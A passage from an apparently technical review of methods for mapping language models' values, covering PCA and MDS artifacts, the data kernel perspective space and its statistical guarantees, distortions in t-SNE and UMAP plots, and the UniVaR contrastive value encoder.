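The usual remedy is to subtract each model's own mean rating, as Rozen and colleagues did. A and C then both become (1.5, 1.5, −1.5, −1.5), B and D both become (−1.5, −1.5, 1.5, 1.5), and the rectangle becomes two points. This is the right result if the extra point was just a rating habit, but it removes a real difference in values if C cared more about everything.

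Subtraction alone also makes the scores for different values tend to correlate negatively. If a questionnaire covers only two values with equal numbers of items, a model that scores above its own mean on one must score below it on the other, so the two scores correlate at −1 even if the raw ratings were unrelated. With ten equally variable scores that sum to zero, the average correlation between them is −1/9. Opposition between two values is therefore weaker evidence for Schwartz's circle after subtraction than in the raw ratings.

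Leaving scale use in the data can be worse. Suppose the contrast between tradition and self-direction shrinks from 3 points per item to 0.5, so that A averages (3.75, 3.75, 3.25, 3.25) over many runs, while C still rates everything one point higher. The rectangle is now 1 unit by 2, so scale use accounts for 80% of the variance and becomes the first axis, even though the models' rating habits haven't changed. This is a realistic worry for language models because their value profiles tend to differ only slightly. The share of variance an axis explains, even if it is 80%, doesn't show whether the axis measures values or scale use.

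### How one gradient becomes an arch

A single dimension of disagreement can also spread over two axes. Suppose five models fall in order from least to most permissive, and four yes/no questions ask whether increasingly controversial acts are acceptable. Each model accepts one more act than the model before it. PCA gives these coordinates:

| Model | Acts it accepts | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|---|
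| 1 | none | −0.97 | 0.44 |
| 2 | first | −0.60 | −0.17 |
| 3 | first two | 0 | −0.54 |
| 4 | first three | 0.60 | −0.17 |
| 5 | all four | 0.97 | 0.44 |

The dots form a U, although the models differ only in how permissive they are. The first axis accounts for 65% of the variance and the second for 18%. Each step from one model to the next changes the answer to a different question, so each step is at right angles to all the others, and PCA flattens this zigzag path into a curve. The second axis separates the two extremes from the middle, and someone naming the axes might mistake it for a separate value such as moderation.

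Diaconis and colleagues analyse a more general case, in which points are equally spaced along a line but only the short distances are reliable. Classical MDS would recover the line if all the distances were exact. They represent the unreliable long distances by replacing each distance d with 1 − e^(−d), which hardly changes short distances but compresses long ones. They prove that the first two eigenvectors are then close to a sine and a cosine wave along the line, so plotting one against the other produces a horseshoe.

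They found this shape in real data from 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 2005. The distance between two members was roughly the share of votes on which they disagreed, compressed in the same way. A three-dimensional MDS map showed two horseshoes, one for each party, and PCA on the votes themselves gave a similar picture. Members' order along the curves mostly matched their ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a group that scores members on 20 votes a year, with some exceptions. Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht, both Republicans, had identical ratings because each took the liberal side on three of the 20 votes, but never on the same one. MDS placed them far apart because its distances depend on individual votes, not totals.

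Maps of language models could easily have the same problem. Yes/no value questions can produce the five-model pattern, and an encoder may compress long distances, for example by placing all clearly different answers about equally far apart. A curved cloud of points is therefore poor evidence for a second value dimension. If the second coordinate is highest or lowest in the middle of the first axis, it is safer to assume that the models differ along one gradient and to compare them by their order along the curve.

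### The data kernel perspective space

The examples so far used ratings, but the same algebra works for free text. The best-studied method is the data kernel perspective space (DKPS), which Hayden Helm, Carey Priebe and their collaborators developed for comparing models by their responses alone. Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues (2026), in *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models*, describe the procedure for n models and m questions:

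1. Ask every model every question r times.
2. Use one fixed encoder to turn each answer into a vector of p numbers.
3. For each model and question, average the r vectors. Model i now has a matrix X̄ᵢ with m rows and p columns.
4. Compute the distance between models i and k as D(i, k) = ‖X̄ᵢ − X̄ₖ‖_F / √m. The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the entries.
5. Apply classical MDS to these distances and keep the first d coordinates.

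The squared distance between two models is thus the squared distance between their average answers to each question, averaged over the questions. Since the distance between models is a straight-line distance, PCA would give the same map if each model's matrix were written out as one long row. With 100 questions and a 768-number encoder, that row would have 76,800 numbers. MDS needs only a table of the distances between models, with one row and one column per model.

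Averaging in step 3 hides how much a model's answers vary, just as it does with ratings. In *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the map may not suit properties that depend on more than the average of a model's answers, and suggest comparing whole distributions of answers instead.

### Do the dots settle down?

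Asking the models the same questions again would give different answers and a slightly different map. *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* (Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues, 2024) proves that the map is consistent, meaning that as the number of repeats, r, grows, it approaches the map that the models' exact average answers would give, apart from rotation, reflection and shift. The proof covers a fixed set of models and questions, a growing set of questions, and growing sets of both. The result holds if the variance of a model's answers, averaged over the questions, becomes negligible compared with r. For growing sets, the proof also assumes that the distances between models approach fixed limits.

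Their version uses raw stress and divides the Frobenius norm by m instead of √m. For a fixed set of questions, this only changes the size of the map. But if the encoder's vectors have limited length, dividing by m makes every distance shrink towards zero as questions are added. The limiting map is then a single point, so consistency would mean very little. Dividing by √m fixes the result, because the expected squared error in a model's matrix is then exactly its average answer variance divided by r, and the same condition makes this error go to zero. *Data Kernel Perspective Space Performance Guarantees for Synthetic Data from Transformer Models* (2026) also divides by m.

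To test the theory, Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues made 50 "models" from LLaMA-3-8B-Chat, each with a different sentence about the statistician R. A. Fisher placed before every question. Some sentences praised his work and others criticised his views on eugenics. The researchers collected 50 answers to each of 174 questions and checked how closely smaller samples reproduced the full map. The error fell with more models, questions or repeated answers, and adding questions appeared to help more than adding repeated answers. However, the full map is itself an estimate, and 50 versions of one model differ in fewer ways than 50 separately trained models.

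Consistency describes what happens eventually. To see how many answers are enough, Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the error in the map is at most a multiple of

c·n/√(mr) + Γ/r

Γ is an upper limit on the variance of a model's answers to any question, and c depends on Γ and other features of the answers. The proof assumes that the averaged answers are bounded and have light tails, that the true map has a fixed number of dimensions, and that the weakest dimension is strong enough to stand out from the noise. For the error to vanish as models are added, the weakest dimension must also grow stronger. One sufficient condition is that the models fall into a fixed number of groups, all models in a group have the same average answers, and no group's share of the models shrinks toward zero. This might hold for many fine-tuned copies of a few base models, but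 it is less plausible for a hundred chatbots from different developers.

The second term, Γ/r, doesn't shrink as questions are added, because DKPS squares the difference on each question before averaging. Positive and negative errors therefore can't cancel, as they partly do in a score averaged over questions, and noise lengthens distances on average. Two identical models will appear some distance apart however many questions there are, and only more answers per question bring them closer. When all models are equally noisy, the noise adds the same amount to every squared distance and doesn't change the direction of the axes on average. A model whose answers vary much more than the others' will appear farther from all of them, and may seem to have unusual values.

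If each average answer vector has a similar length, extra questions don't shrink the first term the way extra repeats do. This is because c includes an upper limit on the length of a model's whole list of average answer vectors, which grows roughly as √m and cancels the √m in the denominator. The theorem then requires r to grow faster than n². For 100 models, n² is 10,000, which is a lot of answers to collect for each question. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (Helm, Johnson and Priebe, 2026) quotes an earlier, stricter version of the theorem, which required r to grow faster than n³.

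These requirements are probably much too cautious. Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues tested the bound on answers from Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, to two questions, one about statistical outliers and one about education and social mobility. With 8 models, the error was 0.0133 and the bound was 0.1054. With 35 models, the error was 0.0064 and the bound was 0.0101. The closeness of the second pair is weak evidence that the bound is tight, because the bound contains a constant that the theory doesn't determine, which they set to 0.0005 in the accompanying simulation. Helm, Johnson and Priebe point out that one answer per question is enough at temperature 0, where a model gives the same answer every time. That answer is the exact average at that setting, though it may not be typical of what users see at higher temperatures.

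### Can the map predict anything?

Stable positions are useful only if they carry information about the models. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, a prediction rule trained on estimated positions eventually performs as well as one trained on the true positions as the numbers of questions and repeats both increase. The theorem doesn't show how much the true positions reveal about the property of interest, so that has to be tested case by case.

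One of their tests comes close to a value question. They made 550 versions of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat by giving each a different introductory sentence, half about Ronald Fisher's statistics and half about his support for eugenics, and mapped the versions by their answers to 100 questions about him. They then asked each version a separate question many times: was Fisher great? The first axis of the map separated the versions by which kind of sentence they had been given, and a version's nearest neighbour helped predict how often it answered yes. In a harder test on 58 separate models, once the map used enough prompts, a model's nearest neighbour predicted how toxic its replies were better than the overall average or its relatives by fine-tuning and merging did.

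Helm, Johnson and Priebe used models' positions to predict their benchmark scores. On a medical exam, with only four questions per model, the predictions had an average error of 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using a model's own score on those four questions gave an error of 0.177, and using the average score of all the other models gave 0.131. With 64 mathematics questions, the model's own score was more accurate, with an error of 0.039 compared with 0.070 for the map's prediction. These studies are good evidence that DKPS positions reflect real differences between models. But toxicity and exam scores aren't values, and a map can predict either one even if none of its axes corresponds to a value such as tradition or fairness.

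### Which questions reveal a difference?

Since the squared distance is an average over questions, irrelevant questions dilute it. If two models' average answers are 3 units apart on ten relevant questions and identical on ninety others, their distance is √(0.1 × 9), or about 0.95, compared with 3 on the ten relevant questions alone.

Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, made this idea precise for the task of sorting models into two classes. They write the squared difference between two models on a question as a sum over a few directions. Each term multiplies a weight for the question by the two models' difference in that direction. Let ρ be the chance that a randomly chosen question has zero weight in a given direction. With k directions and m random questions, the chance that even the best classifier can do no better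 than guessing is at most

k·ρᵐ + γ(n)

where ρ is the largest such chance in any direction, and γ(n) shrinks as the number of models with known classes grows. If ρ is 0.7 and there is one direction, the first term is 0.7 for one question, 0.03 for ten and less than 0.001 for twenty. The result requires equally common classes, at least some questions that reach each direction, and an encoder that preserves some of the difference between the classes. More questions can't make up for too few models with known classes.

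Their most relevant experiment used 100 versions of a Mistral model with different instructions. Half of the versions had an extra sentence telling them to prefer natural, time-tested approaches when giving advice, a leaning similar to Schwartz's value of tradition. A map based on requests for recommendations separated the two halves more easily than one based on factual questions. But the map based on factual questions also did better than chance, so a map can separate models with different leanings even when none of its questions are about values.

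They also estimated each question's weight from the responses, without looking at its content. The questions with high estimated weights classified the models better than a random mixture did, but the estimated division into relevant and irrelevant questions matched the intended one only loosely. Its adjusted Rand index, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.15 and 0.18 in the three experiments. Two of the three other encoders they tried failed to recover the division above chance, both in the experiment with the extra sentence about natural approaches. Subtle leanings in advice may therefore be especially sensitive to the choice of encoder.

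This study instead used the energy distance, which compares the whole distribution of two models' answers. When each model gives one fixed answer per question, the squared energy distance is proportional to the ordinary distance between the two answers. The five yes/no models formed an arch because their squared distances also grew in proportion to the gap between models, so maps based on energy distance can show an arch too.

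### Coordinates depend on the company

A model's position in DKPS depends on the questions, the encoder and the other models in the set. The theorems don't remove this dependence, because the "true" map they describe uses the same questions and encoder. If the encoder mostly records style, collecting more answers will only make the map of style more precise.

The rectangle example shows how the other models affect a model's position. Suppose a fifth model, E, rates all four items 9. The distances among A, B, C and D don't change, but E's overall rating is so far from the rest that scale use now accounts for 70% of the variance and becomes the first axis. A and B, which were 6 units apart on the old first axis, have the same position on the new one. A two-dimensional plot would still separate them, because the data have only two dimensions. In real data with many dimensions, one unusual model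 can move a value contrast to an axis that the plot doesn't show.

Researchers can prevent this by keeping the old axes and calculating where a new model falls on them. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues mention that such out-of-sample methods avoid redrawing the map but give slightly less accurate positions. The old dots then stay where they are, and E would appear 10 units from the centre along the short side. But fixed axes can't show a difference that was absent among the original models. If the original four had all given the same answer about a third value and E disagreed, the map would not show that disagreement.

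## Can the clusters and distances in a t-SNE or UMAP picture be trusted?

The clusters and distances can be trusted only in part. Dots close together on a t-SNE or UMAP plot usually represent near neighbours in the original data. The width of a gap between clusters, the size of a cluster and the position of a lone dot are much less reliable. PCA and MDS are designed to preserve large distances as well as small ones, whereas t-SNE and UMAP keep neighbours together but largely fail to preserve large distances. Readers of a value map, however, tend to take a wide gap as a sign of very different values.

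### How t-SNE draws a map

t-SNE starts from the distances between points, which may be whole models or single answers. For each point i, it turns the distances to all the other points into probabilities:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance from i to j, and the sum covers every point except i. Close neighbours get most of the probability and distant points get almost none. Each point has its own σᵢ, which determines how quickly the probability falls with distance and is small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones.

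The user controls σᵢ through a setting called perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that receive substantial probability. If m neighbours shared the probability equally and all other points had none, the perplexity would be exactly m. In general, it is 2 to the power of the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. t-SNE searches for the σᵢ that gives each point the chosen perplexity. It then averages p(j|i) and p(i|j), which can differ, and divides by the number of points to get pᵢⱼ, so that the values for all ordered pairs add up to 1.

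The dots on the page get a similar set of numbers, computed from their positions y:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + |yᵢ − yⱼ|²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + |yₖ − yₗ|²)⁻¹

The sum covers all pairs of different dots. This curve falls more slowly with distance than the first one, which leaves room on the page for points that are only moderately alike. t-SNE then moves the dots in small steps to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of numbers, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

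loss = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

This loss penalises separated neighbours more than it penalises strangers drawn together. A pair with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01 adds 0.23 to the sum. With the numbers the other way round, the pair adds −0.02. (The total can't fall below zero, because raising q for one pair lowers it for others.)

The dots stop moving when no small step reduces the loss. This can usually happen in many arrangements, so the starting positions matter. If those positions are random, changing the random seed (the number that fixes the computer's random choices) can change the plot.

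### How UMAP draws a map

UMAP, introduced by McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, first builds a network that links each point to its k nearest neighbours. The user chooses k. The strength of the link from i to its neighbour j is

w(i, j) = exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

where ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour therefore always has a strength of 1, however far away it is. UMAP chooses σᵢ so that the k strengths add up to log₂ k. For k = 15, the total is 3.91, so the nearest neighbour gets 1 and the other fourteen share 2.91.

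If a link has strength a from one end and b from the other, UMAP combines them as a + b − ab, which is at least as large as either. If j is i's nearest neighbour, the combined strength is 1 even when i isn't among j's neighbours.

Two dots at distance d on the page have a strength of 1/(1 + αd²ᵝ). The constants α and β depend on a setting called minimum distance, which controls how tightly dots can pack together. McInnes and colleagues describe this setting as essentially aesthetic. UMAP moves the dots to reduce the cross-entropy between the two sets of strengths. In effect, linked dots attract each other and unlinked dots repel. To save time, the program applies the repulsion only to a random sample of dots at each step.

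Once unlinked dots are far apart, moving them farther apart hardly changes the loss. If α and β are both 1, an unlinked pair adds 0.69 to the loss at distance 1, 0.010 at distance 10 and 0.002 at distance 20. The final gap between two clusters with no links between them therefore depends heavily on where the dots started and when the program stopped.

UMAP usually takes its starting positions from eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the network. This makes the layout more stable than a random start would, but the search for neighbours and the sampling of repulsions still involve chance, so plots differ from run to run. McInnes and colleagues tested both methods on a million blood-cell measurements. UMAP's map of a 5% sample matched its full map more closely than t-SNE's map of a sample of any size matched t-SNE's full map. But that 5% sample had 50,000 points, and a value map may have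 fifty. A stable map can also distort the data in the same way each time.

The neighbour count, k, affects what a reader sees more than the minimum distance does. A small k shows fine detail but can break the network into separate pieces, while a large k shows broader structure and blurs the detail. McInnes and colleagues scattered points uniformly at random in a cube, so there were no real clusters. UMAP still showed structure when k was small, which they compare to people seeing constellations among the stars.

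### One plot, many possible inputs

Linderman and Steinerberger (2019) and Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) proved that t-SNE plots show the clusters in the data when those clusters are roughly spherical and far enough apart. A reader of a map also needs to know whether clusters in the plot come from clusters in the data. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2026) show in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that the plot can't establish how strong the clusters in the data are.

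The key step takes one line of algebra. Add a constant C to every squared distance, and each term in the formula for p(j|i) becomes

exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−C / 2σ²) · exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The factor exp(−C/2σ²) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The probabilities and the perplexity stay the same, so t-SNE selects the same σ as before.

Suppose a model has two neighbours at squared distances 1 and 9, and 2σ² is 8. t-SNE assigns them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. It produces the same probabilities if the squared distances are 1001 and 1009, even though the farther neighbour is three times as far away as the nearer one in the first case (3 against 1) and only 0.4% farther in the second (31.76 against 31.64).

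t-SNE can produce the same map whether groups of models are well separated or barely separated. Suppose twenty models form two groups of ten, with a squared distance of 1 within groups and 9 between them. The silhouette score, a common measure of separation, compares a point's average distance a to its own group with its average distance b to the nearest other group, as (b − a)/max(a, b). The score here is 0.67, where 1 would be perfect separation and 0 none. Adding 1000 to every squared distance lowers the score to 0.004 but leaves the set of possible t-SNE plots exactly the same.

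Bergam and colleagues prove that for any clustered dataset and any fraction ε above zero, there is another dataset with the same possible t-SNE plots but a silhouette score only ε times the original's. They built such a dataset from measurements of 2,638 single cells by shrinking the differences between squared distances, adding a constant and using classical MDS to recover points. The two datasets had nearly indistinguishable t-SNE plots, although the clusters in the second were far weaker. The order of the distances was the same in both, so each cell kept its nearest neighbours.

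"Possible plots" here means all the arrangements where t-SNE could stop, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that two particular runs will match. The exact equality fails when researchers first reduce the data with PCA, as is common, though Bergam and colleagues still found similar plots from inputs with very different cluster strengths.

PCA responds differently to the added constant. In the last section's rectangle of four models, the eigenvalues were 36, 4 and 0, and the first axis held 90% of the variance. Adding 1000 to every squared distance raises each eigenvalue by 500, to 536, 504 and 500. PCA finds the same axes, but the first now holds only 35% of the variance, barely more than the third axis. A reader who saw that percentage would know that the contrast between tradition and self-direction was weak compared with everything else.

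### When the added constant is noise

Value maps can contain such a constant even when no one has added it, because equally noisy models produce one, as the last section explained. t-SNE then has an advantage because it removes steady background noise that would otherwise hide the groups, a use that Bergam and colleagues acknowledge.

The advantage depends on how steady the noise is. If the noise adds exactly 1000 to every squared distance, the difference between 1 and 9 is unchanged. If it adds anywhere from 990 to 1010, it can vary by up to 20, which is more than the real difference of 8. t-SNE can then draw these fluctuations as clearly as it would have drawn the groups, and a reader can't tell from the plot which of the two it shows.

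Another of the theorems covers this situation. For any two plots that t-SNE can produce from data with the same number of points, there are two datasets whose squared distances differ by as small a percentage as one likes, one of which can produce the first plot and the other the second. Bergam and colleagues illustrated this by taking 200 points that were all the same distance apart and changing the distances by no more than about 1%. Different changes gave plots with strikingly different shapes. They chose these changes deliberately, so random noise may not have as striking an effect. Still, if a hundred chatbots give broadly similar answers and the encoder places them all about equally far apart, their t-SNE plot may depend mostly on small errors.

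t-SNE can also miss clusters. Bergam and colleagues cite work by Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), who found real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE didn't show even after reasonable tuning. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorems, because those datasets weren't separated as strongly as the theorems require. An unstructured t-SNE plot is therefore weak evidence that models have no groups.

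### Outliers and averages

A model with very unusual values may not stand out on a t-SNE plot, even though a value map should make such a model easy to spot. For each point, the probabilities p(j|i) add up to 1, even if the nearest neighbour is very far away. If the point's dot were far from all the others, its q values would be close to zero and would not match these probabilities. Reducing the loss therefore pulls the dot back towards the rest.

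Bergam and colleagues derived a limit on how far t-SNE can place an outlier from the other points. In a finished plot with many points, the gap between one point and all the others is at most about 3.3 times the width of the others (or 3.3 units, if the others span less than one unit), however extreme the outlier was in the data. In actual plots, the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times the width. In a sample of 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in.

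Points in the middle cause the opposite problem, because they can change the whole picture. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters. They then added one point at the average of all the others, and the clusters disappeared from the plot. With so many dimensions, the points are nearly equidistant, and the average is closer to most of them than they are to one another. The added point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every other point, and t-SNE assigns it probability that would otherwise go to their real neighbours.

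Researchers who map values often want to show averages, such as a language's average over all models. The map of political ideology described earlier marks such averages on a PCA plot, where they do little harm. Including them in the data for t-SNE could hide the groups they summarise.

### Does UMAP have the same weaknesses?

The theorems are about t-SNE, and their proofs don't carry over to UMAP, which has different link strengths and a different loss. But UMAP has a similar property. It computes link strengths from plain distances, not squared ones, after subtracting the distance to each point's nearest neighbour. Neighbours at distances 1, 3 and 5 therefore get the same strengths as neighbours at 1001, 1003 and 1005. Every later step uses only these strengths, so adding a constant to all the distances leaves UMAP's possible plots unchanged.

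Adding a constant to the squared distances changes UMAP's link strengths only slightly. With k = 3, neighbours at distances 1, 3 and 5 have link strengths of 1, 0.41 and 0.17. Adding 1000 to the squared distances makes the distances 31.64, 31.76 and 32.02, and the strengths become 1, 0.48 and 0.11. The three neighbours are now almost equally far away, but the first is still linked about nine times as strongly as the third.

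The experiments of Bergam and colleagues support this. When they gave UMAP the single-cell data and its weakly clustered counterpart, it drew clear clusters in both cases but arranged them differently. It was also very unstable on the 200 nearly equidistant points. Adding one average distorted UMAP's picture less than t-SNE's, although adding several could still change the clusters' shapes a lot. UMAP handled outliers worse, tending to place them deep inside clusters, while t-SNE left them at the edge.

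### How people use these plots

Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers that use projections to explore data. t-SNE appeared in 75 and UMAP in 31. They sorted the uses into seven tasks and judged from earlier benchmarks and user studies which methods suit each. They rated t-SNE and UMAP as suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers. They preferred PCA and MDS for comparing distances between points, distances between clusters, the separation of labelled classes and the density of clusters.

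Papers mostly used suitable methods for the first three tasks. They did so much less often for the other four, including distances between clusters, and t-SNE and UMAP accounted for most of the misuse. About half of the uses of PCA and MDS also counted as at least partial misuse. These figures measure how often researchers chose an unsuitable method for a task, not how often they reached a wrong conclusion, since two clusters that look far apart on a UMAP plot may really be far apart.

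Part of the explanation is habit. Some 44% of the papers gave no reason for choosing their projection. Of 12 researchers whom Jeon and colleagues interviewed, three said they used UMAP because reviewers might criticise another method. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to make the plot easy to interpret or attractive, with well-separated groups. Adjusting by hand is the more worrying habit for value maps, because someone who tries many neighbour counts and keeps the plot with the clearest clusters has partly chosen the result. Of eight specialists in projection methods, five pointed to the convenient software for t-SNE and UMAP as an explanation, and two suggested that people are naturally drawn to clear clusters.

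An earlier version of the paper, by Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), recommended letting software choose the projection. The 2026 version is more cautious, because users who leave everything to software may never learn to spot a bad plot. It advises them to decide what they want to learn from the plot, then pick a method that preserves that information.

Some newer methods preserve more than UMAP does. densMAP tries to keep dense clusters dense and loose ones loose. On a map with one dot per answer, this would help a reader see whether one model's answers vary more than another's, which an ordinary UMAP plot can't show reliably because each point's σ adjusts to its surroundings. UMATO aims to preserve distances across the whole plot better, which matters more for comparing groups of models. Starting t-SNE or UMAP from a PCA map, as Kobak and Linderman (2021) recommend, is another simple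 improvement, because the overall arrangement then begins with some relation to the original distances.

t-SNE and UMAP are still useful for exploring answers. A researcher with 50,000 answers to value questions can't read them all, and a PCA plot may show them as one cloud. A t-SNE or UMAP plot can show which answers are similar, reveal a batch of refusals or suggest a group that nobody expected. The researcher can then check for that group by reading the answers or comparing distances in the original data. McInnes and colleagues claim that UMAP preserves more of the overall structure than t-SNE, but they also say that it may not be the best choice when that structure is the main interest, and they recommend methods such as PCA when the axes need a meaning.

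Specialists haven't settled how far to trust these plots. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, say that the field has fundamental debates and gives users no clear guidance. For example, specialists disagree about using the plots to find outliers. Jeon and colleagues rate t-SNE and UMAP as suitable, citing a user study in which people did best with these methods, while Bergam and colleagues call t-SNE the wrong tool. They may mean different things by an outlier. A point just outside a cluster can remain visible as a stray dot, but a plot that limits the size of every gap can't show that a point is extremely far from everything else. That distance is usually what matters for a model with unusual values, and it is safer to check it in the original table.

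### Twenty models and fifteen neighbours

Many value maps have few points. Suppose a researcher gives UMAP one profile for each of twenty models and sets k to 15, a common choice. UMAP then links each model to 15 of the 19 others. If the models form two groups of ten, each model has only nine others in its own group, so at least six of its links must go to the other group.

Small groups have a worse problem. A link's strength can't exceed 1, but each model's 15 strengths must add up to 3.91. If a model's own group can't supply that much, the rest has to go to outsiders, no matter how different they are:

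| Models in the group | Links to the group | Links to outsiders | Least total strength of links to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 3.91 |
| 2 | 1 | 14 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 2 | 13 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 4 | 11 | close to 0 |

The table assumes that a model's nearest neighbours are the others in its group. If a developer had only two models on the map, UMAP would link them strongly to the other models even if the developer had trained very unusual values into both. UMAP also gives a single unusual model a full-strength link to whichever model is nearest.

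Lowering k to 3 avoids this but makes the picture depend more on chance. Even if all twenty models had identical values, random variation in their answers would give each one three nearest neighbours, and UMAP would draw them as small groups. t-SNE has the same problem. With twenty models, its perplexity can't exceed 19, and at 19 t-SNE must assign every pair of models the same probability, which erases the differences between them. A low perplexity, like a low k, relies on a few neighbours that may be near by chance.

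McInnes and colleagues say that UMAP's approximations can produce poor maps of fewer than about 500 points. A map of only the 106 models that Zhang and colleagues studied would have far fewer. The 190 distances between twenty models fit in one table, and PCA or MDS can map the models without a setting for the number of neighbours.

Plotting every answer separately gives more dots but doesn't fully solve the problem. If twenty models each answer 100 questions, the map has 2,000 dots. Each answer shares its question with 19 others, which may well be its nearest neighbours because they are about the same topic. With k = 15, all of an answer's links could go to these 19, and the clusters would represent topics such as abortion, taxation and religion instead of models. UniVaR's UMAP plot also has one dot per answer, so it depends on the encoder to remove this effect.

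### Placing models on a map of people

Researchers may also want to fit UMAP to a large human survey and then add models to the finished map. This avoids the small-sample problem, since a survey can have thousands of respondents. But basic UMAP has no formula for turning a new profile into a position. A common procedure is to find the new model's k nearest respondents and compute the strength of its link to each. The model's dot starts at the weighted average of those respondents' dots and is then adjusted while all the other dots stay fixed.

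This works well for a model that resembles some of the respondents. If the model resembles none of them, the procedure still chooses k neighbours, and with k = 15 it still adjusts σ until the strengths add up to 3.91. That total is the same whether the nearest respondents are 0.5 or 5 units away, and the map has no region for a profile unlike any respondent's. The model's dot will therefore probably land among the respondents nearest to it, even if their answers are very different from its own.

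The map can be more misleading when it includes several unusual models. Suppose thirty models rate universalism much higher and power much lower than any human respondent does. They will probably have many of the same nearest respondents, so their dots will gather in one small area of the human map. A reader might conclude that the models share the values of the people there, even though the models' ratings are far outside the human range.

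This argument is based on how the algorithm works, and experiments support it only indirectly. Bergam and colleagues saw UMAP place distant outliers inside clusters, but those outliers were in the data UMAP was fitted to. Refitting UMAP to people and models together would create the same situation, so it is unlikely to solve the problem.

*Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray, 2021) describes versions of UMAP that can place new points. One of them, parametric UMAP, trains a neural network to compute a position from a profile. This makes it easy to add points, but the network is trained only on the respondents' profiles, so the position it computes for a very different profile is unreliable.

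A PCA map with fixed axes handles some of these cases better because it can place an unusual model far from everyone else, as it did with model E in the last section. With any of these methods, a researcher can use the original scores to measure the distance from each model to its nearest respondent, then compare it with the usual distance between respondents and their nearest neighbours. If people are typically 0.5 units from their nearest neighbour and a model is 5 units from its own, the model's position among the human dots is very weak evidence of whose values it shares.

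## Can an encoder be trained to pick out values and ignore wording?

Cahyawijaya and colleagues trained an encoder, UniVaR (Universal Value Representation), that largely ignores the topic of an answer and responds to which model wrote it and in which language (NAACL 2025). It is less clear whether the encoder responds to the values in the answer or to wording typical of the model or language. No other group seems to have published a replication, so most of the evidence comes from the team's own tests.

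### A million answers, all in English

The team started from 87 values in well-known studies of people, including Schwartz's theory and the WVS. GPT-4 wrote 50 scenarios for each value, and Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral, turned them into questions. One question is whether the model being tested would put its own needs or those of its community first. The researchers removed irrelevant questions by hand, which left 4,296. Mixtral then rephrased each one four times, bringing the total to 21,480.

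The translation model NLLB-200 translated the English questions into 24 other languages. Fifteen chat models from 2023–24 answered in whichever of the 25 languages they support. The team trained the encoder on answers from eight of them, including Mixtral, Aya 101 and ChatGLM-3, and kept the other seven, including ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Llama 3, for testing.

Cahyawijaya and colleagues treat each model-language pair as having its own values. They report 127 pairs, but the languages listed for each model in their appendix add up to 115. Of those 115 pairs, 42 belong to the training models. If each of the 42 answered all 21,480 questions, they would give about 900,000 answers, which fits the reported figure of roughly a million.

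NLLB then translated every non-English question and answer back into English. Without this step, the encoder could have distinguished Chinese answers from German ones by their script or vocabulary alone.

### Two views and one loss

Contrastive training teaches an encoder to give similar vectors to items with the same label and different vectors to items with different labels. In UniVaR, each label is a pair made up of a model and a language. Each training step draws two sets of questions and answers, called views, from the same pair. One view might contain Mixtral's German answers about overtime and vaccination, and the other its German answers about gender roles and charity. The encoder turns each view into a vector and learns to make the two vectors similar to each other and different from those of other pairs.

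The training minimises a quantity called the InfoNCE loss:

loss = −(1/B) Σᵢ log [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)]

B is the number of pairs of views in the batch, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the first view of item i and the second view of item j. The constant τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. Given a first view, the encoder has to find the matching second view among all those in the batch, as in a multiple-choice test.

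Here is an invented batch of three, with τ = 0.1. Each row gives the similarity of one first view to the three second views:

| First view | Mixtral, German | ChatGLM, Chinese | Aya, Arabic | Probability of the right match | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, German | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| ChatGLM, Chinese | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Aya, Arabic | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 1.41 |

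The average loss is 0.71. An encoder that gave all the views equal similarity would have a loss of log 3, or 1.10. In the last row, the encoder gives Aya's Arabic answers a higher similarity to ChatGLM's Chinese answers (0.7) than to Aya's other Arabic answers (0.6). Training changes the encoder's weights to raise the 0.6 relative to the 0.7. UniVaR started from Nomic Embed v1, a general encoder with 137 million parameters, and trained it in batches of 64.

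A lower loss also guarantees more mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one view from the other. The mutual information is at least log B minus the loss, which is 0.39 in the example. Cahyawijaya and colleagues reason that if the two views share only values, an encoder that preserves the shared information must preserve values.

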